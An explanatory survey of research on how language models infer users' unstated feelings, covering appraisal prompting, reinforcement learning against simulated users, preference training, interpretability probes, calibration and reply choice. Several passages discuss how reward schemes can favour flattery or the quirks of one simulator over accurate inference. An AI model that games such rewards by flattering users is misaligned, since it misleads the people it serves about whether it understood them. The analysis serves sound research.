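In 2021 Sabour and colleagues could reasonably argue that COMET had knowledge that general language models lacked. Current models have learned from so many stories about people that developers can prompt them for the appraisals directly. Given the user's message and some instructions, the model writes an appraisal and then produces an emotion or a reply. For the promotion message, a developer might tell the model to state what the user hoped for, who decided the outcome, and whether the user could have changed it, and then how the user feels. This needs no extra training, and the developer can read the appraisal to see where it went wrong.

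The gains so far are small. In *Appraisal Theory-Informed Emotion Prediction*, Wang, Teotia and colleagues (2026) split the task into identifying what the speaker expected, whether something violated that expectation, and how the speaker's emotion changed as a result. They tested eight language models on four collections of conversations. Giving a model the expectation improved its accuracy by at most 2.4%, and giving it only the violation often lowered accuracy.

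That pattern makes sense for the promotion message. "The user did not get the job" is a violation only if the user expected to get it, and someone who applied out of duty may have hoped not to get it. A model that receives only the violation has to guess the expectation. The models also predicted too often that a speaker's emotion would stay the same. This is a serious fault in a dialogue system, which needs to detect when a user who began by joking about the promotion no longer finds it funny.

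The gain from step-by-step reasoning was larger, at 6.9 percentage points, in the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues. The models and tests differ, but the stories in that experiment stated the appraisals, so this kind of reasoning may help more with drawing a conclusion from an appraisal than with finding the appraisal.

An appraisal can also change as a story goes on. Schäfer, Wagner and Klinger (2026), in *Appraisal Trajectories in Narratives Reveal Distinct Patterns of Emotion Evocation*, gave a language model the first sentence of each five-sentence story, then the first two sentences, and so on to the end. At each stage the model rated 21 appraisals from 1 to 5. The 13,000 stories came from the same project as the loudspeaker example, with 1,000 for each of 12 emotions and 1,000 with no emotion.

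Pleasantness rose steadily through stories about joy, but fell and then recovered in stories about relief. The person's own responsibility rose in stories about trust and fell in stories about anger, but ended at about the same score in both. A system that rated only the finished story would miss that difference. Users may need several messages to tell a story, so updating the appraisals after each message seems better than rating only the last one.

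Schäfer and colleagues also tested whether the model needed to be given the emotion in advance. Supplying it changed most ratings by less than one point, which they take as evidence that the text contains enough cues. However, the model's rating on the question about standards rose by 1.4 points when it was told that a story was about shame, and by 1.1 points for guilt. A dialogue system that labelled a user "ashamed" early on might similarly infer wrongdoing from an innocent story, and then treat that wrongdoing as confirmation of the label.

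These results are tentative. Schäfer and colleagues used one model and ran the experiment once. Another language model wrote the stories to produce particular emotions, so the cues are probably clearer than those in users' messages. On descriptions of events that people had rated, the model's typical error (root mean square) was about 1.5 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.40 for an older model trained for the task. An error that large could easily lead the model to infer that nobody could have changed the outcome when the user could have.

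### Rewarding a model for improving a simulated user's mood

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning changes the model. The model tries out replies, and an algorithm makes those that earned a high reward more likely in future. Finding a reward is difficult. A program can check whether the answer to a sum is right, but many different replies to the promotion message could be good.

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulated user called SAGE. A language model plays a person with a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and an intention that it must not reveal. One simulated person wants to pour out their feelings, another wants practical advice, and another wants to hear that they did nothing wrong. After each reply from the dialogue system, the simulator writes down the person's thoughts, raises or lowers an emotion score between 0 and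 100 by at most 10 points, and answers in the resulting mood.

Zhang and colleagues designed SAGE as a test. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, turned it into a training method. If e is the emotion score at the end of the conversation, the reward is:

reward = e ÷ 100

After training on 500 simulated people, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, raised its average score on 100 new ones from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models available. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The best version had to write out its reasoning before each reply. Without that step, the model reached only 61.7 and tended to settle on safe lines such as "I'm here for you", so thinking about the particular person evidently earned some reward.

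However, the simulator's instructions define the emotion score as how much the simulated person enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it, so the reward doesn't measure whether the model inferred the right feeling. Suppose the person is relieved about the lost promotion, and the model replies, "You were so generous to your sister." They may enjoy the compliment, which would raise the reward even though the model didn't infer their relief. Inferring a feeling raises the reward only when it leads to a reply that the person likes better.

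The simulated people want different things. Of the 500 used in training, 57 want praise, 66 want someone to agree that they are not at fault, and another 66 want a critical analysis of what went wrong. A model that flattered everyone should lose points with that last group, though how many depends on the simulator. The standard version was fairly lenient, and its simulated people could respond well to general encouragement even when the reply missed their goal. Wang, Ma and colleagues also made a stricter version, in which the simulated people reveal less about themselves and reward only replies that address what they want. The trained model scored 59.6 on this version.

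Later researchers have mostly refined the reward. *MICA* (2026) rewards the change in the simulated user's state after each reply instead of the state itself, because a poor reply to a cheerful user could otherwise earn more than an excellent reply to a miserable one. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, also reward each turn, and their simulator keeps two scores from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the system:

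turn reward = ½ × (fall in negative emotion ÷ 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship ÷ 100)

A reply that lowers negative emotion by 10 points and improves the relationship by 4 earns a turn reward of 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. If the other two replies in the conversation earn 0.01 and −0.02, the average is 0.02. The method subtracts this average from each turn reward, leaving 0.05, −0.01 and −0.04. This gives more credit to the replies that helped more. Because the adjusted rewards add up to zero, they don't change the total credit for the conversation, which still depends on how it ended. When Zhu and colleagues removed the turn rewards, the trained model's final score fell from +22.4 to −4.9, on a scale where 0 means that the user ended as they began and 100 means that the conversation fully met its target.

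*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes most methods for applying the same criteria throughout a conversation, even though a user may want reassurance at first, then understanding, and only later advice. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this with separate rewards for the user's emotional and cognitive states, weighted by what the user needs at that moment. A simulator provides both the states and the needs.

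### People or the simulator?

A model could earn all these rewards by learning which replies one particular language model scores highly. Testing it with a different simulator would check for this.

| Trained model | Simulator used for the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ma and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3, as in training | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-Max, as in training | −22.4 | +22.4 |
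| Zhu and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, new to the model | −23.7 | +16.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | SAGE, new to the model | 16.3 | 28.7 |

Zhu and colleagues' model gained 44.8 points with the simulator used to train it and 40.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator. About nine-tenths of the gain carried over, which is good evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of its training simulator. The gain shrank more in conversations about comforting someone or building rapport than in those about apologising for a mistake or refusing a demand. Zhu and colleagues suggest that warmth and comfort are more a matter of taste, so the two simulators may rate them differently.

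But simulators can share mistakes, because they are all language models trained on similar text. If they all overestimate how much people like to hear their feelings described, a test with a second simulator won't reveal it. Simulators also have different biases. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, each of the two simulators gave an inflated score to the model it was based on. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o as the simulator, the average score of the tested models rose from 46.5 to 64.8, partly because GPT-4o rewarded lines like "Everything will be fine!" The ranking of the models changed much less.

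Evidence from people is more limited. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of .82 between SAGE's emotion scores and scores on a questionnaire that counselling researchers use to assess relationships, but DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire, using the simulator's own written thoughts. In a better test, four people read 100 points in conversations and judged whether the emotion score should rise or fall. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with one another 78.5% of the time. SAGE therefore models observers' expectations fairly well, but not necessarily what a real user would feel.

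Zhu and colleagues also had people converse with pairs of models and choose the better one, collecting more than 4,000 judgements. The resulting ranking correlated .82 with one simulator's ranking and .70 with the other's. People's judgements depended more than the simulators' on whether a model placed itself on the user's side, as in "let's figure this out together". The comparison covered 15 existing models but not the newly trained ones, so it supports using the simulator as a rough judge but doesn't show that people would prefer models trained against it.

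The trained models have probably learned something general about how to comfort people, but these experiments barely address whether they have become better at inferring what a particular person feels. To find out, researchers would have to let real users talk to a model before and after training, and ask them each time what they had been feeling and whether the model had inferred it correctly.

### What preference training rewards

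Most general assistants have not gone through any of this specialised training. They get much of their manner from preference training, in which people (or other models) compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the assistant to write replies that it scores highly. In the standard version, if replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then:

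P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula depends only on the difference in score, not on what the user felt. A correct inference increases the reward only to the extent that it makes the judges prefer the reply.

Preference training can help with unstated feelings, because judges are likely to mark down a reply that obviously misreads the user's mood. It can also teach an assistant to be warm whatever the user feels. Zhu and colleagues found that most existing models did best when they had to comfort a user or build rapport, and that all 15 left the user worse off when the models had to hold firm under pressure. They link this pattern to the supportive style that ordinary training encourages. They did not compare models before and after preference training, so the link is only a plausible explanation.

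Some invented numbers show how rewarding pleasing replies can fail to reward inference. Suppose that a friendly but general reply to the promotion message always gets 7 out of 10 from users. A reply that recognises disappointment gets 9 if the user is disappointed and 2 if they aren't. With the earlier estimate of 0.62 for disappointment, the more specific reply can expect:

0.62 × 9 + 0.38 × 2 = 6.34

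The general reply has the higher expected reward. If the assistant became better at reading such messages and could be 70% sure, the specific reply's expected reward would still be only 6.9. Training favours the general reply until the assistant can be more than about 71% sure. The general reply may well be the right one to send, but below that threshold the assistant earns no extra reward for understanding the message better.

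Who rates the replies also matters. A rater other than the user can reward only the feeling they would infer themselves, so training on their ratings amounts to training on observer labels. The user is in a better position to judge, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether they liked the reply because it was kind, because it took their side against the hiring panel, or because it was right about the relief they hadn't mentioned.

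## What happens inside a language model when a feeling is implied

A kind reply to the promotion message could come from a model that inferred disappointment, or from one that has learned to reply kindly to everything. Researchers look for better evidence in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer updates the numbers for each token, partly using information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention.

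In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic makes Claude and has since replaced this model with newer ones.

### Finding a direction for each emotion

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, including "envious", "proud" and "relieved" but not "disappointed". Claude wrote 12 stories for each word on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. One topic was two colleagues who are both candidates for the same promotion. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

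The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The average for all the envy stories is mostly not about envy, because every story also has characters, sentences and a plot. They therefore subtracted the part that the emotions have in common:

envy direction = average for envy stories − average across all emotions

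Suppose a model had only two numbers per token instead of thousands. If the envy stories average (5, 4) and the emotions together average (5, 2), subtracting the second average from the first leaves (0, 2), so only the second number distinguishes envy. To read envy from a new message, the researchers measure how closely the direction of its activations matches that of (0, 2), on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A message with activations of (3, 4) would score 0.8, and one with (4, 3) would score 0.6. A direction used this way is called a probe, a simple measurement that reads a concept from a model's internal activity. The researchers also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral conversations.

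The stories don't name the emotion, but they show it through obvious signs, such as a nervous character's sweaty palms and hammering heart. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, quotes the Anthropic researchers' own warning that such probes may be biased towards "stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion". The promotion message has no such signs and mentions only a lost job and a dinner.

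### Testing the directions on unstated feelings

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog died that morning after fourteen years, and in another, the user's daughter has just taken her first steps. The probe reading for the intended emotion generally stood out, so the probes do not respond only to the names of emotions.

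The model could still be responding to other emotional wording. The guilt message ends with "I feel terrible", and the user in the "loving" message still feels "grateful" every morning. The anger message is also about a promotion, which went to a coworker who had taken credit for the user's work, but it ends with "I want to scream." A program that had only learned to connect screaming with anger could identify the emotion in that message correctly.

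In another test, a user reports taking some Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and the researchers change only the dose, from safe to dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, the "afraid" reading rises with the dose and the "calm" reading falls. Emotional wording can't explain this, because the wording stays the same. The digit alone can't explain it either, because when the researchers compared 1,000 with 8,000 milligrams in a similar message, early layers showed no clear difference between the "1" and the "8". The "terrified" reading rose only in later layers, which combine the number with the rest of the message.

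This is good evidence that the model interprets the situation. But the user in the second message feels "really great", not terrified. Their pain has gone, and they want help getting more of the drug. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the reading as the model's assessment of the situation rather than the emotion the user expresses. A dialogue system that treated it as the user's feeling would wrongly tell them that they were frightened.

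In the third test, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been really "hard" or "good" lately. Both versions then have the same sentence about a big anniversary party. In early layers, the "happy" reading differs between the versions at "hard" and "good", but barely during the party sentence. In late layers, the difference persists through the party sentence and is very large just before the reply. The late-layer reading therefore can't depend only on the words at that point in the text.

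However, "hard" and "good" already describe how the marriage is going, so the model can carry a stated judgement forward without inferring one. A version closer to the promotion message would compare the readings for "I took her out to dinner" after a mention of a lost promotion with those after a mention of the sister's birthday.

Other tests show the same change from words in the early layers to context in the later ones. Early layers give similar readings whether or not someone is feeling an emotion, and later layers separate the two cases. The researchers also wrote 16 texts in which two people have different emotions. When a later sentence refers back to one of them, for example as "her", the reading for that person's emotion rises again in the later layers. Interpreting the promotion message requires something similar, since it involves two people who may feel very differently. But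 the 16 texts state both emotions, so the model only has to match each one to the right person.

### The user's feeling and the tone of the reply

When a user is sad, a good reply is often a little sad too, so a high "sad" reading could reflect either the user's feeling or the tone of the reply. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages that call for a reply in a different tone from the user's. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they're nothing to worry about. The researchers took readings at the punctuation mark that ends the user's message, at the last token before the reply, and in the first 20 tokens of the model's reply.

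The "loving" reading rose between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply in every case. Readings taken just before the reply also correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional tone (.87) than readings taken at the end of the message did (.59).

This changes what the twelve messages show, because the researchers took those readings just before the reply too. A high "sad" reading after the message about the dog suggests that the model was about to write something sad. To do that appropriately, it probably had to register that a dog's death is sad, so the result is still evidence of inference, but only indirect evidence about what the user feels. All twelve messages also raised the "loving" reading, whatever emotion they were meant to evoke, so the promotion message might raise it too, whether the user was miserable or relieved.

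To measure this more directly, the researchers used dialogues between a person and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a random emotion. They computed directions for each speaker's emotion twice, once from that speaker's own turns and once from the other speaker's turns. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were much the same whether the person or the AI was speaking, and so were the directions for the other speaker's emotion. But the two sets were nearly at right angles, so the model seems to represent the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference, which suggests that the model has no special representation for the user.

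While the model writes its reply, the user is the other speaker, so the "other speaker" directions are the natural place to look for the user's feeling. They also seem to contain part of the model's reaction to that feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model by adding some of these directions to its activations after a plain greeting. The model apologised for an inconvenience nobody had mentioned when they added the direction for an angry other speaker, and wrote "Don't worry, I'm here to help" when they added the one for a nervous other speaker.

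Some of the relationships are harder to explain. For example, the current-speaker emotions closest to a *happy* other speaker include "disgusted" and "horrified". The researchers caution that quirks in the artificial dialogues may account for some of these patterns.

### The search for a lasting record

A user might mention a promotion in their first message and, in their fifth, ask for help with a card for their sister. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model's activations record a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, even when the speaker is hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions in artificial scenarios, each beginning with a description of how a character felt. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the 10% of scenarios held out from training.

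| What the character does | Accuracy (guessing would give 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about characters with another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

All five scores are far above chance, but the probe failed on natural text. When the researchers ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion, and the readings were very low overall. The researchers suggest that the probe had learned peculiarities of its training scenarios.

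The scores support that suspicion, because a probe that detected emotion should not do so more easily when the character hides it. The lowest score came from the neutral topics, where the researchers used existing conversations and generated only the introduction. In the other four conditions, a language model wrote the character's words from instructions that included the emotion, and could have left traces of it in the text. The introductions also stated the emotion, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the model retained this information, not that it could infer an unstated feeling.

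The study therefore doesn't show that a model keeps a lasting record of anyone's emotional state, or that it loses track of the user's feelings. The record might take a form that a simple probe can't read, or the model might use attention to retrieve the emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant. Anthropic describes the emotion directions as mainly "local", meaning they track whatever emotion matters most for the current or upcoming text. The model could still connect the card with the lost promotion, because the first message remains in the conversation. But a developer who measured these directions during the request for a card might find no sign of the user's feelings.

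The same search also found directions that responded mostly to the act of hiding an emotion, although the researchers had expected that they might capture the hidden emotion itself. The directions came from dialogues like one in which Cameron, an artificial character who has missed out on promotion three times and has medical bills to pay, calmly tells a coworker that the colleague who got the job will do well. The anger direction responded when people in a situation that might anger them wrote "I am not angry" or "it's okay". Steering with the fear direction made a character who had received a death threat insist, "I'm not afraid of anything."

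The directions for hidden positive emotions were harder to interpret, and some directions also responded to strongly positive messages, which the researchers can't explain.

### Repeating the work on other models

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, the numbers that define the model, so other researchers have repeated parts of the study on models that anyone can download. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found that in two small ones, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the emotion directions differ from one another mainly in valence, as they do in Claude. The correlation with human ratings of valence peaked at .76 in Apertus and .83 in Gemma, compared with .81 in Claude.

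The pattern peaked at different depths in the two models. In Apertus it emerged about halfway through the layers and stayed strong, while in Gemma it appeared early and then collapsed. Arousal, the intensity of an emotion, was less consistent. Its correlation with human ratings reached .45 with stories written by Gemma but no more than .21 with stories written by Apertus. So a probe that works in one model won't necessarily work at the same depth in another, and its results depend partly on which model wrote the stories.

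Hollowell used a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, and had Claude write another 205,200 stories. The correlation with human valence ratings was .72, but it was already .48 in the numbers that Gemma stores for each token before any layer has processed the text. A sensible arrangement of emotions is therefore weak evidence that a model infers feelings, because some of it comes directly from the stories' vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues concede something similar and treat the arrangement mainly as a sanity check.

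The replication failed on the twelve user messages, which are more relevant to unstated feelings. On Hollowell's strict test, the readings matched none of the messages to its intended emotion, apparently because some directions give higher readings than others whatever the message. Correcting for this brought the intended emotion into the top 15 for all twelve, but Hollowell introduced the correction after seeing the failure and treats it only as a clue. The test was also harder than the original because Hollowell took the readings at the end of the user's message and used Gemma 2 27B, a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. The failure doesn't refute the result for Claude, but it is a reason not to assume that the result holds for language models in general.

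Hollowell's results on ordinary documents suggest that similar emotions are especially hard to tell apart. The directions picked out emotional passages, but 16 directions for varieties of fear responded most strongly to many of the same passages, which often described a racing heart. If the same is true of other emotions, a probe might distinguish relief from envy in the promotion message, because they differ in valence, but be less reliable at distinguishing envy from hurt.

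### Changing the activations

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude how an unspecified man feels and steered its activations along directions for different emotions as it completed the sentence "He feels". Each direction made the matching emotion word more likely, so these directions can influence which feeling the model attributes to someone. But the prompt described no events, so the experiment doesn't show that the directions influence which feeling the model infers from a story.

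In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used descriptions of events with self-reported labels, chosen from 13 emotions, and ratings of 23 appraisals. In ten open models, probes could detect the emotion by about the middle layers. The researchers then copied activations from one description into the model's processing of another with a different emotion. If the answer changes to match the first description, the copied activations must contain information that determines the answer.

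Tak and colleagues found that copying only the output of the attention mechanism worked in a narrow band of middle layers, such as layers 9 to 11 of the 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. They think these layers gather emotional information from the description and bring it to the point where the model produces its answer.

In Llama 3.2 1B, they also tested the link between appraisals and emotions. They found a direction for each appraisal, such as how pleasant the event was or whether someone else was responsible, and removed whatever it shared with the other appraisals. They then added the remainder to the activations:

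new activations = old activations + β × appraisal direction

A positive β strengthens the appraisal and a negative β weakens it. At layer 9, strengthening the appraisal that someone else was responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it led to more answers of "guilt". Strengthening pleasantness produced more answers of joy and pride, and weakening it produced more answers of sadness, guilt and anger. People report the same links between their own appraisals and emotions. A similar test on the promotion message would strengthen the hiring panel's responsibility inside the model, without changing the text, and check whether the model's answer moved towards anger.

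The result is consistent with the idea that models use appraisals to infer feelings from events, but it doesn't establish that they do. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions. If the direction for "someone else did this" overlaps with the direction for anger, strengthening one also strengthens the other, even if the model doesn't reason from blame to anger. The emotion was also readable by the middle layers, whereas the appraisal signals were undetectable in the early layers and strong near the end. If the model used appraisals to work out the emotion, one would expect them to appear first.

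Llama 3.2 1B is also a very small model, and the researchers analysed only descriptions for which it had chosen the same emotion as the person. That restriction is reasonable for studying how a model reaches a correct answer, but it excludes the descriptions the model found hardest, which probably include many that resemble the promotion message.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) shows, on the simpler task of classifying text as positive or negative, that a model can rely little on emotion directions in its activations even when a probe can use them to classify text accurately. In two small Qwen models, a probe that used only eight of these directions classified 88.7% and 90.7% of tweets correctly. Yet weakening the directions reduced the models' own accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than equally large changes in random directions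 did. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The small losses don't prove that the models ignore emotion, because the models may get the same information from other directions, and matching the size of the changes can leave part of the emotion directions in place. But an accurate probe isn't enough to show that a model relies on what the probe detects. For the promotion message, one could test for such reliance by removing a direction for disappointment and checking whether the model still inferred disappointment.

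## Choosing whether to name the feeling, ask, or say nothing

Even with a perfect probe for disappointment, the system would still have to decide what to write to the disappointed person. It has at least five options.

| Option | Sample reply to the promotion message |
|---|---|
| Name the feeling | "You're disappointed, and you took her out anyway." |
| Offer it tentatively | "I wonder if part of you was disappointed, even while you were celebrating with her." |
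| Ask | "Were you hoping to get it yourself?" |
| Adjust the tone silently | "It was kind of you to take her out." |
| Just answer the request (if the user also wants a card) | "Congratulations on the new job!" |

Adjusting the reply silently also depends on an inference. The system leaves out the "What wonderful news!" that it might send to someone whose sister had beaten only strangers. If the user turns out to be delighted, the reply is a little flat but does hardly any harm. However, because the reply mentions no feeling, the user has nothing to correct, and a wrong guess can go on affecting the tone for the rest of the conversation.

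Even when a system just answers the request, it can attribute feelings to the user. In a card written for the user to send, "I'm so happy for you" states a feeling the user may not have, and "You deserved it" states a judgment they may not hold. "Congratulations on the new job!" does neither, and the user can add whatever is true.

### A worked decision

Some invented values show how the choice depends on the probability. Let naming the feeling correctly be worth 1, naming it wrongly cost 2, and asking be worth 0.3. Saying nothing about feelings, with or without a change of tone, is worth 0. If p is the probability that the user is disappointed, the average value of naming disappointment is:

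p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

Naming the feeling is better than saying nothing when p is above 0.67, and better than asking when p is above about 0.77. The earlier estimate of p for the promotion message was 0.62, which makes naming worth −0.14, so the system should ask.

The thresholds depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do. It does little harm if the user enjoys talking about feelings and readily corrects the system, but far more if the feeling is envy, because telling someone that they envy their sister is close to an accusation.

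| Cost of naming wrongly | Naming beats silence above | Naming beats asking above | Better choice at 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.53 | Name |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | Ask |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.88 | Ask |

Naming the feeling tentatively helps less when the guess is right, but it also does less harm when the guess is wrong, because the user can easily dismiss it. Suppose its value is 0.7 when right and −0.6 when wrong. With the original values for the other options, it is the best choice when the probability of being right is between about 0.69 and 0.82. Below that range the system should ask, and above it the system can name the feeling plainly.

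With these values silence never wins, because asking is always worth 0.3. That can't be right for every user. Someone who only wants a card may find a question about their hopes a nuisance, and if the nuisance costs 0.5, asking is worth −0.2. A tentative remark about disappointment would probably be just as unwelcome, and the same cost would lower its value at 0.62 from about 0.21 to −0.29. The system should then simply write the card. (Signs of a crisis change the costs so much that they need thresholds of their own.)

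The calculation also treats a guess as either right or wrong. A user who is mostly proud of their sister and slightly disappointed might dislike a reply that mentions only the disappointment, even though the guess is correct.

### Whether the probability can be trusted

The thresholds are useful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that inferences it gives an 80% chance are right about 80% of the time. Suppose a system puts the chance of disappointment at 0.9 but is right in only 70% of such cases. It calculates the value of naming the feeling as 0.7, but the true value is 0.1, and asking would have been better.

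Evidence on emotions suggests this kind of error is common, at least in older open models. For *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026), Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write 4,731 short scenarios that convey feelings without naming them. Three English instructors judged whether each scenario's main character felt each of eight emotions, and the researchers put the same yes-or-no questions to several models. The models assigned their own answers an average probability of 0.92 to 0.998, depending on the model, but those answers matched the instructors' majority only 71% to 84% of the time.

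Even those accuracy figures overstate performance. The average scenario had 1.77 emotions out of eight, so a program that answered "no" for every emotion would have been right about 78% of the time. To name a feeling, a system needs to be right when it answers "yes", which is harder.

The models also stated their confidence in words, on a scale from 1 to 5, and by this measure some were underconfident. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings averaged 0.47 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1, but the model was right 84% of the time. A system built on this model might name feelings constantly if its developer used the internal probabilities, and almost never if the developer used the ratings. Mistral-Nemo's ratings, however, were close to its accuracy.

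These results are for small or ageing models and fictional characters, and the instructors agreed only moderately. There is less evidence on how well calibrated newer commercial models are about emotions. On general tasks, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. The promotion message is a hard case, so a developer should expect overconfidence there until tests show otherwise.

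A developer can correct for a model's overconfidence without retraining it. If users confirm only 70% of the guesses the system makes with 0.9 confidence, the system can treat 0.9 as 0.7 when it chooses a reply. This correction requires users willing to report what they felt.

### What a question can supply

A good question is about an appraisal that the user left out. "Were you hoping to get it?" is about their goal. "Did you think you would?" is about their expectations, and someone who hoped for the job without expecting it may have been ready for the news. "How did they decide?" lets the user say who was responsible, which helps the system distinguish anger at the panel from regret about a poor interview.

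The earlier probabilities (a 0.7 chance that the user badly wanted the job, and a 0.8 or 0.2 chance of disappointment depending on whether they did) show where the value of asking comes from. If the user answers "yes, badly", naming disappointment becomes worth 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4. If they answer "not really", naming it would be worth −1.4, so the system says nothing about disappointment and gets 0. The average is:

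0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.28

That is close to the 0.3 assumed above. The question is useful because the answer can change the reply. Asking which restaurant they went to may be friendly, but the answer probably wouldn't tell the system whether to mention disappointment.

This assumes that the user answers candidly and doesn't say "not really" to save face. The wording also matters, since "Were you disappointed?" suggests an answer that a polite user may simply accept, while "How was the dinner?" leaves room for relief or pride. A user who has answered three questions without getting any help may also reasonably feel interviewed.

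### Using earlier conversations

Stored notes from earlier conversations can sometimes make the question unnecessary. Suppose a note records that the user dreaded the new job's longer hours, and that such a remark is five times as likely from someone who doesn't badly want the job as from someone who does. The chance that the user badly wanted it then falls from 0.7 to about 0.32, and the chance of disappointment falls from 0.62 to about 0.39. The system can use this to avoid a clumsy condolence.

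But the note may be out of date. The user could have since come to like the idea of longer hours, and a system that relies on the note would then miss a disappointment that a stranger would have guessed.

Notes are even riskier when they contain the system's own inferences. "Said they dreaded the longer hours" records what the user wrote, but "Envious of sister" may be a guess from one conversation. If the system stores that guess as a fact, it will later treat it as evidence. It seems safer to store the user's statements and infer the feeling again each time.

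A remembered detail can also be intrusive even when it is accurate. "You told me in March that she always gets what you want" might startle a user who was venting and had forgotten the remark. Using the detail only to adjust the tone is gentler, but the user can't see why the tone was adjusted and so can't point out that things have changed. A reasonable compromise is to mention remembered facts about the situation when they help with the request, and to leave remembered feelings for the user to bring up. Users should also be able to read and delete the system's notes.

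### What counsellors do with a guess

Counsellors decide many times an hour whether to name a client's feeling, ask about it, or say nothing. In reflective listening, which the psychologist Carl Rogers made central to therapy, the counsellor restates the client's meaning in other words. Rogers came to dislike the phrase "reflection of feelings" because it made the practice sound like a technique. He said he was checking whether he had understood the client.

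Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, distinguishes simple reflections from complex ones. A simple reflection, such as "You both applied, and she got it," stays close to what the user wrote, while a complex one, such as "You were hoping this one would be yours," adds a guess. The simple reflection is a useful addition to the five options above because it can hardly be wrong and still shows that the system has noticed the user's side of the story.

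Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to phrase reflections as statements, since a question requires an answer and can put people on the defensive. They also advise understating a feeling when in doubt. Someone who hears "a bit let down" may go on to explain how much it hurt, but is more likely to back away from the subject after hearing "devastated".

The advice about understatement carries over to text more easily than the advice about statements. A counsellor can make "You're disappointed" sound like a guess by tone of voice, and can see at once if the client frowns. On a screen the same words look like a verdict, so the system has to express doubt in the wording. But "It sounds as if you're envious of your sister" is still an accusation, and a system that begins every message with "It sounds as if" will soon irritate people.

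All of this is clinical advice, and it doesn't establish how much better a tentative reflection works than an assertive one in a chat window. Many users of a general assistant also haven't agreed to talk about their feelings, as clients have, and users of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant complained when it made assumptions about how they felt.

### What makes people feel heard

The experimental evidence is better on whether a reply from an AI can make people feel heard. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either a person or an AI, sometimes with a false label. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, and the AI was also better at detecting emotions. Participants also rated the accuracy of the reply they received,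 so this judgment came from the person in the situation rather than an outside reader.

The kind of support the AI offered may have mattered as much as its ability to detect emotions in making people feel heard. In a follow-up study, outside raters found that the AI offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions than human responders did. Yin and colleagues think practical suggestions may do less to make someone feel heard. A person who responds to the promotion message with tips for the next interview could still have fully understood the disappointment.

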